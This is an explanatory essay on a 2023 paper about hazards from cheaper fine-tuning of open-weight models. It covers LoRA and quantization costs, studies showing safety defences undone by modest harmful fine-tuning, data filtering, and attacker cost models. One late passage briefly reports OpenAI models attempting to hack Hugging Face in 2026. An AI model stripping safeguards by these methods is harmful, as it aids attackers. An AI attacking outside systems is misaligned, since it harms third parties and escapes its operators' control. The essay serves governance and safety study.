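# Hazards from Cheaper Fine-Tuning of Downloadable AI Models: The 2023 Paper by Chan, Bucknall, Bradley and Krueger

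## What the 2023 paper argued and who wrote it

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run and alter. The weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and they determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Someone who has the weights, the design of the network and some fairly simple code has the whole working model. OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, and let the public use it only through the company's servers. Meta made the weights of Llama 2 public in July of that year.

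People often call such models "open source", but the term is imprecise. Llama 2's licence, for instance, forbids using its outputs to train other large language models. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) set licence terms aside because breaches are hard to trace and a person planning serious harm will ignore the terms. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) prefer "open-weight", meaning only that the public can download the weights.

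Developers train large models in stages. The first stage, pretraining, accounts for most of the cost and teaches the model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. Developers use it to turn the model into a polite assistant that refuses requests for, say, bomb-making instructions. They can add a second safeguard by filtering the model's inputs and outputs. Anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune the model further for any purpose and run it without the filters.

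*Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) argues that cheaper fine-tuning may help more people to do harm and may leave more models without anyone able to check them. ("Downloadable" is their word for open-weight, and a foundation model is a general-purpose one that others can adapt to many tasks.) Alan Chan was at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and at the Université de Montréal. Ben Bucknall, an independent researcher, worked on the paper as an intern with Chan and with David Krueger, who was at the University of Cambridge. Herbie Bradley was at Cambridge too, and at the British government's AI Safety Institute. They presented the work as a spotlight paper at a workshop on Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research, part of the NeurIPS 2023 machine-learning conference, and posted a version to the preprint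 server arXiv on 22 December 2023. They ran no experiments and argued from other people's results. The main text is a few pages long, and a good deal of the reasoning is in the appendices.

### Hazard, and two ways of raising it

Chan and colleagues take their notion of risk from an earlier paper by Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Hazard is how severe and widespread the sources of harm are. Exposure is how much people come into contact with those sources, and vulnerability is how badly they suffer when harm occurs. For a river, hazard is how often and how high it floods, exposure is how many houses are on the floodplain, and vulnerability is how much damage water does to a house.

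The four authors analyse only hazard, for lack of space, and say they plan to extend the analysis later. If hazard doubles while better defences cut vulnerability to a third, risk falls by a third. A reader can therefore accept everything in the paper and still think the world is getting safer. The authors partly concede this, saying that attacks might become more common yet do less damage in total, because defenders also benefit from cheaper fine-tuning.

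Chan and colleagues see two developments that could raise hazard. One is cost reduction, meaning research that reduces the amount of computing needed to reach a given capability by fine-tuning. Suppose a group already wants to carry out an attack, such as the chemical attack in the paper's worked example. A suitably trained model could help it through the difficult parts, so cheaper fine-tuning lowers what the group must spend without changing what it hopes to gain. The attack then becomes worthwhile for more such groups, unless cheaper fine-tuning also helps states deter them by at least as much, which Chan and colleagues think unlikely. Their claim is about would-be attackers as a population, not about each one, and they say it applies better to the next generation of models than to those of 2023.

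The other development is cost sharing, in which many people split the cost of fine-tuning by pooling their computers or combining models they have trained separately. Even without meaning harm, people who want a model for their own purposes, or who like building and giving away models, produce more systems capable enough to need testing for dangerous abilities. Testing is slow, expensive and unreliable, and it is hard to make scattered, possibly anonymous developers pay for it, so some capable models go unchecked. Harm could then come from misuse, or from a model behaving in ways its makers did not intend.

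Removing safeguards plays a small part in the paper, as one step of the cost-reduction argument in an appendix. Chan and colleagues judge that it is probably "extremely cheap" and requires no hard-to-find data. They are much less sure that an attacker could add a dangerous ability the model never had, because the right training examples may not be available. If removing safeguards already cost next to nothing in 2023, further price drops could hardly change that step, so the argument has to rest on the harder work of adding or restoring abilities.

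In another appendix, the authors address the objection that large companies also benefit from cheaper methods, so small actors may not gain any ground. They answer that companies run short of people before they run short of computing power, so a company can pursue only a handful of projects at once, however cheap each becomes. They compare the staffs of OpenAI (375), Anthropic (160) and DeepMind (about 1,000) with the open-source community as a whole. This is a fair reply about the range of projects a company can take on, but it has less force for any single capability that a large company decides to pursue.

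### How the claim changed between versions

The paper's abstract exists in more than one version. In the version on the workshop's own page, Chan and colleagues write that more accessible fine-tuning "will likely increase hazard", by enabling malicious non-state actors and by "diffusing responsibility for harms". They list as a limitation that they do not evaluate the potential benefits of more accessible fine-tuning. In the arXiv version, they write that it "may increase hazards" and cite difficulty of oversight instead of diffused responsibility, and the paper now has a section on benefits. The arXiv abstract also appears in a published index of the workshop's papers.

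The revision left "will likely increase hazard" in the introduction of the arXiv version, while the later sections and the conclusion have "may". "May" better describes what the authors establish, because they leave much open about training data and the balance between attack and defence.

The move from responsibility to oversight shifts the focus from who answers for harm afterwards to who examines a model beforehand. The arXiv version lists the difficulty of assigning liability among topics for future work.

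### The benefits it grants, and the comparison with company services

In a short section on benefits, Chan, Bucknall, Bradley and Krueger concede that academics and independent researchers need to fine-tune models to understand them and make them safer, and that lower costs let poorly funded groups take part. Their example is a study of the "reversal curse", in which Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on statements of the form "B is A" often cannot infer that A is B. For instance, a model might learn that a certain woman wrote a certain book, but fail to name her when asked who wrote it.

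Chan and colleagues also say that speakers of minority languages could benefit. A central developer is unlikely to adapt its model to hundreds of these languages, but volunteers could adapt an open-weight model to a language they speak. The last benefit the paper describes is political. By default, rich companies and states will use these models for their own purposes, and may use them to shape what the public believes. If civil society can fine-tune capable models too, it can build its own, for instance to check facts in the media.

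The volunteers adapting a model to their language would rely on the same cost reduction and cost sharing that raise the hazard. Making fine-tuning more expensive for everyone would therefore raise their costs too, which helps explain why the authors look for remedies aimed at particular harmful tasks or kinds of knowledge. The authors do not weigh benefits against hazards or conclude that developers should stop releasing weights.

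By 2023, OpenAI and others also let customers fine-tune models that stayed on the company's servers. Customers did this through an application programming interface, or API, which lets their software send instructions to the company's. Chan and colleagues compare this route with fine-tuning open-weight models in another appendix. The company's service is easier for a beginner because the company supplies both the computing power and the training code. It was also cheap. OpenAI charged $0.80 per 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) to fine-tune its gpt-3.5-turbo model, so a training set of a million tokens, roughly 750,000 words, cost eight dollars.

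Customers gave up control in exchange. OpenAI did not disclose whether its service adjusted all of a model's weights or only some, and a provider could withdraw an old model at any time. But the provider could also inspect the training data and refuse it. Nobody can screen the data of a person working with downloaded weights. The authors therefore concentrate on open-weight models, where they expect both more benefit and more harm.

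The contrast is one of degree, because Chan and colleagues already warned that a provider's filters might be easy to get round, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues note that several later demonstrations of harmful fine-tuning went through companies' own services. But a company can still undo a mistake in a model it hosts. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the model flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to the earlier version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released the same year, which Casper, O'Brien and colleagues put at more than 3 million downloads a month.

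### The argument over openness in 2023

Chan and colleagues open by granting that software engineers and cryptographers broadly regard openness as the best guarantee of security. Their paper joined an existing dispute over whether the same is true of AI.

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning, responded to a proposal for safety standards and licences for the most capable models. He argued that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee that it will never be used for harm. In his view, the only way to prevent misuse was to limit access to the full model to a few companies, which would give those companies, and anyone who stole the model from them, power over everyone else. He wanted governments to regulate harmful uses instead of the development of models, and he expected a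 broad public with good models to defend itself better than a handful of firms could defend it.

Howard accepted the premise of the hazard argument. He wrote that an open model "can still never provide the same safety guarantees" as a closed one, since anyone can fine-tune it for new tasks. He and Chan's group disagree about whether defenders equipped with open models will outdo attackers, and about how dangerous the alternative to openness is.

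Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more practical case against licences. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, they estimated that Falcon, then one of the best open models, had cost under $1 million to train. They argued that prices were falling so fast that licences would provide a delay of a few years at most, and would concentrate the industry in the meantime. Chan and colleagues agree that training costs will keep falling, but they expect a longer delay. They roughly calculate that it will take about 12 years for the cost of pretraining a GPT-4-class model to fall to $1,000, and they think such a delay could be extremely useful for building defences.

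Kapoor and Narayanan supported some controls. In *Three Ideas for Regulating Generative AI*, a follow-up in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, they proposed that developers test open models publicly before release. They also wanted governments to strengthen the targets of attacks, such as social media platforms and software codebases. This second proposal mainly addresses exposure and vulnerability, the factors in the risk formula that Chan and colleagues left out. Some of the apparent disagreement comes from the two sides looking at different factors.

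Anderljung and Hazell (2023) supported some restrictions in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, but their position was more measured than Howard's portrayal of his opponents suggests. They warned that limits on what models can do, or on who may use them, can easily block more good use than bad, a problem they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They considered such limits justified when the possible harm is great, other measures fall short and a narrowly targeted restriction is available.

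Seger and colleagues went further in a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI. They accepted that open release had so far done more good than harm for most software and AI. But they argued that the risks could outweigh the benefits for some highly capable models expected soon, and that developers should not release the weights of those models, "at least not initially". They recommended that any assessment before release consider how others might fine-tune the model, and suggested alternatives such as staged release. Chan, Bucknall, Anderljung and Hazell were among the report's 22 authors, though the group stated that authorship did not mean agreement with every claim.

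The report also stressed that nobody can take back published weights, which is much of why the narrower hazards paper matters in practice. A developer judges a release by what fine-tuning costs at the time, but the weights are still in circulation after that cost falls.

Nine days before the paper appeared on arXiv, Stanford HAI's *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) set out the benefits of open models and called for more attention to marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. Marginal risk has since become a standard test for arguments about the hazards of open models.

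### What the authors did next to it

Three of the four also looked for ways to give researchers the benefits of open weights without publishing the weights. For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Bucknall and Trager surveyed published safety research and interviewed AI researchers, some of whom had dropped projects because they could not get sufficient access to suitable models. They proposed "research APIs" through which trusted outsiders could, among other things, fine-tune a company's model. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Kolt and colleagues, including Bucknall, Chan and Krueger, made a similar case for auditors. They argued that an auditor who can only send a model questions may miss dormant harmful abilities that fine-tuning would let the auditor search for. They also described an arrangement in which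 the auditor can run any test on the model but cannot copy its weights.

These proposals weaken the safety research argument for open release if companies provide the access. They do little for speakers of minority languages, or for anyone worried about concentrated power, since the company still decides who gets access.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues cite the 2023 paper among earlier work on the risks and benefits of open-weight models. Krueger has since moved to the University of Montreal and founded the nonprofit Evitable. In Democracy Now!'s *Amid Growing Fears of Rogue AI* (August 2026), he called for regulation and moratoriums to halt the development of more powerful AI, which goes much further than anything in the 2023 paper.

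The public argument over open weights has meanwhile grown louder and more national in tone. Microsoft (2026) published an open letter presenting a strong open ecosystem as the measure of American leadership in AI. Willison (2026), a programmer with a widely read blog, noted that Anthropic had not signed one of that summer's open letters. Anthropic replied three days later, warning about cyberattacks and biological attacks, and said it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

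## What makes fine-tuning cheaper, and what can make harmful fine-tuning costlier

Fine-tuning requires memory, computation and training data. Memory is often the hardest to get, because the model usually has to fit on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do the arithmetic, and GPU memory is much more expensive than ordinary memory. Chan and colleagues list four kinds of research that make fine-tuning cheaper: better algorithms, synthetic data, methods that train only a small part of the model, and quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits.

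### Better algorithms and synthetic data

In ordinary training, the computer runs text through the model, measures the error in its predictions, and works backwards to find how to adjust each weight. Adam, a standard method for making these adjustments, keeps two running averages for every weight, which can take up more memory than the weights themselves. Older methods don't keep these averages, but they are sensitive to their settings, so the user needs time and computing power to find ones that work. Some newer methods skip the backward calculation and estimate the adjustments from forward runs alone. The user can also keep the model in ordinary memory and move one layer at a time onto the GPU, which uses less of the GPU's expensive memory but takes longer because of the data transfers.

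Synthetic data is training text written by a model, which costs less than paying people to write it. By 2023, some researchers had found that training on generated text made models worse, while others had found that it made them better. Researchers also disagreed about fine-tuning a small model on a larger one's answers. This was cheap and made the small model sound better, but critics found little improvement in its accuracy. Chan and colleagues thought it plausible that synthetic data would become more effective. If it did, attackers could get suitable training examples more easily.

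Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) found in *QLoRA* that 9,000 well-chosen examples produced a better chatbot than 450,000 examples from another collection. A small dataset can be enough, but only with the right examples, which someone without expertise in the subject may be unable to write or recognise.

Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, scored close to leading American models on popular benchmarks but did much worse in mathematics and in an independent British test of hacking ability. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggested that the company may have trained it on a stronger model's outputs. If that guess is right, the uneven results would fit the critics' view that imitation copies some abilities better than others.

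### Training a small part of the model

Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices, or grids of numbers. In *LoRA* (short for "low-rank adaptation"), Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed keeping these matrices fixed and training a small correction to each.

Take a matrix W with d rows and k columns. Full fine-tuning can change all d × k numbers in it. LoRA restricts the change to the product of two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns, and A with r rows and k columns:

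new matrix = W + BA

The number r is the rank. At rank 1, the change is like a multiplication table, with one number for each row, one for each column, and their product in each cell. At higher ranks, it is the sum of r such tables. Together, B and A contain r(d + k) numbers, and training changes only these. The user can then add BA to W, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 175 billion weights. Each matrix to be corrected has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, or about 151 million numbers. At rank 4, the correction to one matrix has 4 × (12,288 + 12,288) = 98,304 numbers. Correcting two matrices in each of the model's 96 layers takes about 18.9 million numbers, roughly one for every 9,300 weights in the model. Hu and colleagues report that the correction file is about 35 megabytes, while the model is 350 gigabytes. A hundred customised versions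 sharing one copy of the model would therefore take up 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes.

Chan and colleagues write that training fewer parameters reduces the total computation. LoRA reduces it by about a third, far less than the ten-thousandfold cut in trainable parameters. For a model with N weights, producing a prediction takes about 2N operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each weight. Tracing the error back through the model takes another 2N, and calculating an adjustment for every weight takes 2N more, for a total of about 6N. LoRA avoids almost all of the last 2N, which leaves about 4N. It still has to make the prediction and trace the error back through the frozen weights to reach the small matrices.

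Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) derives the same ratio for a single square matrix of width d. Full fine-tuning takes 3d² multiply-and-add steps, and LoRA takes 2d² + 6dr, where r is LoRA's rank. For GPT-3's matrices at rank 4, the second term adds 0.1 per cent to the first. Hu and colleagues measured a slightly smaller gain. With LoRA, each GPU processed 43.1 tokens a second instead of 32.5, which cuts training time by a quarter.

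The larger saving is in memory. With LoRA, Adam stores running averages only for the small matrices, and the memory needed to fine-tune GPT-3 fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. That reduces the number of 80-gigabyte GPUs required from 15 to 5.

Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, provided the user applies it to all the layers and not only to the matrices Hu and colleagues chose. LoRA falls behind when the dataset contains more information than its small matrices can hold. In reinforcement learning, where the model learns from a score for each attempt, even rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning. One of the lab's runs used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. If each attempt yields one bit of information, the rank-1 correction had 3 million trainable numbers in which to store about 320,000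 bits.

LoRA is therefore well suited to changing how a model uses what it already knows. Teaching a model a large body of new knowledge takes a higher rank and, above all, the text to learn from. Lack of skill is less of an obstacle than it was, because Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models, has published a guide, *LoRA Without Regret*, with instructions for reproducing the lab's results using free software.

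### Storing each weight in fewer bits

After LoRA removes most of the overhead, the memory still in use mainly holds the model itself. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, which allow 65,536 different values. Quantization rounds the weights to a much shorter list of values. Storing each weight in 4 bits allows only 16 values and cuts the model to a quarter of the size.

Crude rounding would damage the model, so Dettmers and colleagues divided the weights into blocks of 64 and gave each block its own scale. An unusually large weight then affected the rounding only within its own block. They also chose the 16 values to match the bell-shaped distribution of weights in a trained network, with more values near zero. Compressing the scales saved about another 3 gigabytes on a model with 65 billion weights.

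Fine-tuning that model in full takes more than 780 gigabytes of memory, or 12 bytes per weight. A typical breakdown would be two bytes for the weight, two for its adjustment and eight for Adam's two averages. Stored at 4 bits (half a byte) each, the frozen weights take 32.5 gigabytes, and their scales take about one more. That leaves about 14 gigabytes of a 48-gigabyte GPU for the LoRA matrices and intermediate results. Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned the model on one such GPU in 24 hours. If renting one costs $2 an hour, the run costs $48.

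The saving is again in memory. The computer expands the weights to 16 bits whenever it uses them, so the arithmetic stays at about 4N operations per token.

The resulting chatbot, Guanaco, reached 99.3 per cent of ChatGPT's score on one benchmark, with GPT-4 as the judge. Dettmers and colleagues warned that such benchmarks were not trustworthy. In their head-to-head contests, GPT-4's rating implied that it would beat Guanaco almost nine times in ten, though GPT-4 judged those too. The cheap run produced a good chatbot but did not close the gap with the best model of the day.

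Others soon went below 4 bits. *ModuLoRA* (2023) gives the memory needed to fine-tune Meta's LLaMA models on short texts, one at a time:

| Weights in the model | LoRA, full precision | LoRA, 4-bit | LoRA, 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 38.4 GB | 5.2 GB | 3.2 GB |
| 13 billion | 73.9 GB | 8.6 GB | 5.4 GB |
| 30 billion | 183.3 GB | 19.5 GB | 11.4 GB |
| 65 billion | 360.4 GB | 36.7 GB | 21.8 GB |

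A high-end consumer graphics card has 24 gigabytes of memory, enough for the 30-billion-weight model at 4 bits and barely enough for the largest model at 2 bits. Longer texts need more memory. *AQLoRA* (2026) reports that a newer model with 14 billion weights needs 12 to 14 gibibytes (a gibibyte is slightly more than a gigabyte) with 4-bit methods, while its 16-bit weights alone would not fit on the card.

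### Where the savings run out

The largest open-weight models have grown faster than these methods can shrink them. Moonshot AI says its Kimi K3 model has 2.8 trillion weights. At half a byte each, they take up 1,400 gigabytes. Holding them would take 18 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 59 consumer cards, and training would need more memory on top of that. A Hugging Face user reported that the download is 1.54 terabytes and that converting the model to 4 bits saves nothing, because Moonshot already publishes it in that form.

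Computation is less of a problem. K3 is a "mixture of experts", a design in which each token passes through only a fraction of the weights, in this case 104 billion. By the 4N rule, LoRA training takes about 416 billion operations per token, less than the 700 billion for GPT-3. But different tokens use different experts, so the whole model has to be accessible during training. Keeping part of it in ordinary memory would reduce the number of GPUs needed but slow down training.

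Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, conclude that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the risk of misuse of these models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, develops open models and has an interest in that conclusion, but the memory calculations support it. However, memory requirements are a barrier only for the largest models, and an attacker who can manage with a 30-billion-weight model still needs just one graphics card.

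### Defences that more training wears down

Chan and colleagues hoped that developers could raise the cost of harmful fine-tuning without raising it for other uses, and they pointed to two ideas. One was the "self-destructing model" of Peter Henderson and colleagues, who built a proof of concept by training a model against simulated attacks. They wanted fine-tuning the model for a chosen harmful task to be as hard as training a new one from scratch, which would cancel the benefit of downloading it. The other idea was machine unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model.

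The usual measure of a safeguard's success is tamper resistance, meaning how much further training it withstands before it fails. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make the work onerous enough. It is therefore useful to ask how much a defence adds to the attacker's costs.

Most defences so far make harmful fine-tuning only slightly costlier. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) reviewed fifteen defences, including Henderson's. Some aim to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Others let it learn but try to make its general ability collapse in the process, leaving the attacker with a useless model. The team tested six defences on four open-weight models with seven or eight billion weights. They fine-tuned each defended model on the same 9,000 harmful examples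 for three full passes, at three training settings, for 72 runs in total.

All 72 runs produced a more harmful model than the one released. On a scale from 0 to 1, harmfulness rose by 0.372 on average. On Llama 3.1, at the most aggressive setting, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528. In most runs, harmfulness rose within the first pass through the training data, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model.

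If the examples averaged 500 tokens, three passes would take about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations for an eight-billion-weight model, by the 4N rule. A data-centre GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would finish in about 18 minutes. Most of these defences therefore add minutes of computing at best.

Some attacks damaged the model. On Qwen3, a defence called VAA held final harmfulness to 0.241, but the attack lowered the model's average score on general tests from 0.455 to 0.255, close to the score expected from guessing on four-option questions. On Zephyr, another of the four models, VAA kept harmfulness below 0.07 throughout. But the defended model scored only 0.425 on the general tests at release, against 0.664 without the defence, so ordinary users would have had a less capable model.

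Zloczower and colleagues ran each setting once, with one dataset. They did not test Henderson's method or any defence that works mainly by removing harmful information from the model. Their result is strong evidence against trusting a defence that has passed only a short test, but weaker evidence about the methods they did not test.

### Keeping knowledge out from the start

Chan and colleagues gave removing information about chemical synthesis from training datasets as an example of unlearning. Strictly, that is a different method, because it acts before the model has learned anything, and it has since produced better results than unlearning.

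In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. For some models, they first filtered out biology text potentially relevant to biological weapons. They compiled a list of indicative terms from about 24,000 specialist documents and flagged any training document that contained two or more. The strictest version discarded everything flagged, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training set. A milder version used a small classifier to keep harmless flagged documents in the final stage of training. Filtering with both the term list and the classifier took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

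The filtered models did far worse on questions about the removed subjects, scoring near chance in one format, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The questions test factual knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and do not measure whether anyone could make a weapon.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to train the knowledge back in. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had consistently failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated, harmless text did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid "circuit breaking", an alternative method that scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects.

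The attack still cost little money. It took 17 hours on two GPUs, which comes to about $100 if each rents for $3 an hour. It used roughly one token for every 1,800 in the original training, so the experiment does not show that filtering meets Henderson's standard of making an attack as hard as training a model from scratch. Suitable text was the scarcer resource. The attack made two passes over some 150 million tokens of specialist material, more than a thousand books' worth, and attackers may not have that much text for many harmful skills. Filtering seems to work largely by making attackers need large amounts of data that is hard to obtain.

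The filtered models could still use information they were given, and did well when O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no combination of defences worked when the team both fine-tuned a model and gave it the relevant passages. They note that a person who can find such passages could also read them without the model, which limits the extra help it gives.

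The team also trained models on false biology, on the theory that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than gaps in knowledge would be to fill. This approach did not convincingly improve on filtering, and training the filtered models further on the false documents often raised their scores.

Casper and colleagues judge that filtering works best when it removes a whole scientific or engineering field, and that it works much less well against general tendencies, such as a willingness to produce abuse, or against narrow scientific topics. Results also depend on how the developer applies the filter. For example, researchers found one filter ineffective when OpenAI applied it to gpt-oss. It is also unclear whether a model can lose its skill at attacking computer systems without becoming worse at defending them, since both draw on much the same knowledge.

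Moonshot has tried this with a commercial model. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (October 2026) reported that the company had deliberately weakened the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro, K3's successor, before publishing the weights. Moonshot cut data on hacking, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) describes the model as built on the same base as K3, with most of the differences in later training. If so, Moonshot removed data at a much later stage of training than O'Brien and colleagues did, after the base model had learned whatever its pretraining data contained about hacking. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises major advances in coding, which probably also make the model better at breaking software. According to Maier, Moonshot measured the drop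 in the model's ability to write working exploits, but a pre-release measurement does not show how much of that ability fine-tuning would restore. K3.1 Pro is about the same size as K3, so the hardware needed to fine-tune it probably deters more attackers than the missing data does.

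## Whether cheaper fine-tuning leads to more malicious use

Fine-tuning a mid-sized open-weight model now costs tens of dollars, and most defences add little to the bill. Whether more people will carry out attacks as a result is a separate matter. Chan and colleagues argue that they probably will. Their example is small groups, with no state behind them, that want to carry out a chemical attack, and they think the same reasoning covers other attacks for which suitable training data exist. The argument has five premises:

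1. Such groups already have their motives. Cheaper fine-tuning does not change what they hope to gain, so it can only affect their costs.
2. A fine-tuned model can lower those costs by coaching a group through work it does not understand.
3. Developers will try to keep dangerous abilities out of their models, but undoing safeguards is very cheap.
4. Public data may be enough to add knowledge that a model lacks, though this is uncertain.
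5. States gain little from cheaper fine-tuning when they try to identify attackers or punish them.

If all this is right, an attack becomes more worthwhile for these groups on the whole, and more of them will attack. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with two curves. The first shows how many groups there are at each level of net benefit, which is what a group gains from an attack minus what the attack costs it. The second shows the same groups after fine-tuning gets cheaper, and it lies further to the right because their net benefits are higher. If a group attacks only when its net benefit is above zero, the shift leads some groups to attack that otherwise wouldn't.

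To support the claim about coaching, Chan et al. note that models connected to outside tools could already do some chemistry in 2023. They also cite the failed attacks of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as evidence that minor mistakes can defeat a plot, so a model that fills only small gaps in knowledge could still help an attacker.

### How much the computing bill matters

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack costs a group 100 units: 2 for the computing used in fine-tuning and 98 for materials, skills, time and the risk of arrest. If fine-tuning becomes 90 per cent cheaper, the group saves 1.8 units. If the model's advice is good enough to cut the other costs by a fifth, the group saves 19.6 units, more than ten times as much.

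A saving of 1.8 units could still matter, because would-be attackers are in the tail of the distribution. Suppose the average group values an attack at 70 units but it costs 100, and net benefit across groups follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 units. About 14 out of 10,000 such groups would gain from an attack. Saving 1.8 units raises that to 24, and saving 19.6 raises it to roughly 1,500. These results depend heavily on the shape of the curve, which nobody knows.

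The savings from cheaper fine-tuning are also limited. If a model's help is worth 20 units and fine-tuning costs 50, a group will do without the model. If the cost drops to 5, the group will use the model and come out 15 units ahead. But if fine-tuning cost only 2 units before the drop, the group was already using the model and can save at most 2 more. In 2023, fine-tuning a 65-billion-weight model for about $48 was probably already cheap enough that a lower price would save little. Further price cuts should therefore matter most where costs are still high, as with very large models and heavier kinds of training such as reinforcement learning.

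### Data and know-how

Chan and colleagues accept that some groups lack expertise more than computing power. They expect the programming to be a minor obstacle, since tutorials and free software are plentiful. Finding the right training data is harder, though the difficulty depends on the subject. Some of the relevant knowledge is public, and a model can explain academic research to a layperson. A group that asks a model also avoids approaching a human expert, who might alert the police.

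However, much laboratory skill is tacit: specialists learn it by practice and rarely write it down. If it is not on the internet, an attacker cannot easily train a model on it. Chan and colleagues also cite Michael Montague's argument that the main obstacle to biological weapons is testing, which seems far harder than synthesis. They conclude that public data may be enough to help an attacker, but that "substantial uncertainty" remains about adding new capabilities. In later experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, filtered models substantially resisted training on about 300 million tokens of specialist text, which suggests that this uncertainty was justified.

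### What defenders gain

The premise about states rests on two current limits that cheaper fine-tuning does not ease. To identify an attacker, a state needs sensors in the right places, and Chan and colleagues think a shortage of sensors hinders investigators more than difficulty processing information does. When an attack crosses a border, jurisdiction is usually the obstacle to punishment.

This is a reasonable account of deterrence, but defenders can also make attacks fail. This matters most in computer security, where a defender who finds a flaw first can repair it. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) notes that the winning team in the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. Chan and colleagues allow for this kind of gain when they say that more attacks might do less total damage.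 In their appendix, though, they weigh only attribution and punishment against the attackers' savings, so their analysis does not settle which side gains more overall.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, expects attackers to do better than defenders, because attackers need only one successful exploit, while defenders have to guard every way in and cannot fully trust unreliable AI tools inside important systems. Zhang also cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards the same view, at least for the short term.

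A case from July 2026 gives some support to the other side. OpenAI models tried to hack Hugging Face, and the company fought back with the help of open-weight models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. One of them was GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* calls the incident a breach, so the defence may not have been complete. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, considers this overstated. The case shows that a well-staffed technology company can use an open model to defend itself, but a hospital or a small firm may not be able to.

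### Whether attackers could simply wait

One objection to the argument is that dangerous abilities will spread anyway. If better algorithms keep making pretraining cheaper, a group will eventually be able to train its own model from scratch, and cheap fine-tuning will make little difference.

Chan and colleagues answer with the 12-year estimate. They take $100 million as the cost of training GPT-4 and assume that it halves every nine months. The time until it reaches $1,000 is then

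9 × log₂($100,000,000 ÷ $1,000) = 9 × 16.6 ≈ 150 months

or twelve and a half years. The nine-month figure comes from a study of computer vision, and progress in language models could be faster. If the cost halves every six months, the wait is about 100 months, a little over eight years. A group that can spend $100,000 would wait 90 months at the slower rate and 60 at the faster one. Even the shortest of these waits is five years, and throughout that time downloading a model is much cheaper than training one. As an answer to the objection, the calculation holds up.

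The cost of pretraining is less convincing as a reason to expect time for building defences, although Chan et al. also use it that way. Once one company has paid for pretraining and published the weights, nobody else needs to pay for it. Defenders can therefore count only on the time between the first closed model with a dangerous ability and the first open-weight model that matches it.

That delay is much shorter than twelve years. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open and closed models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer simulated attacks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier. On the longer attacks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released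 between January and September 2025.

Other estimates are similar or somewhat longer. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rates the model's overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses outside data to put the general gap at four to eight months. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, puts it at less than a year on prominent benchmarks.

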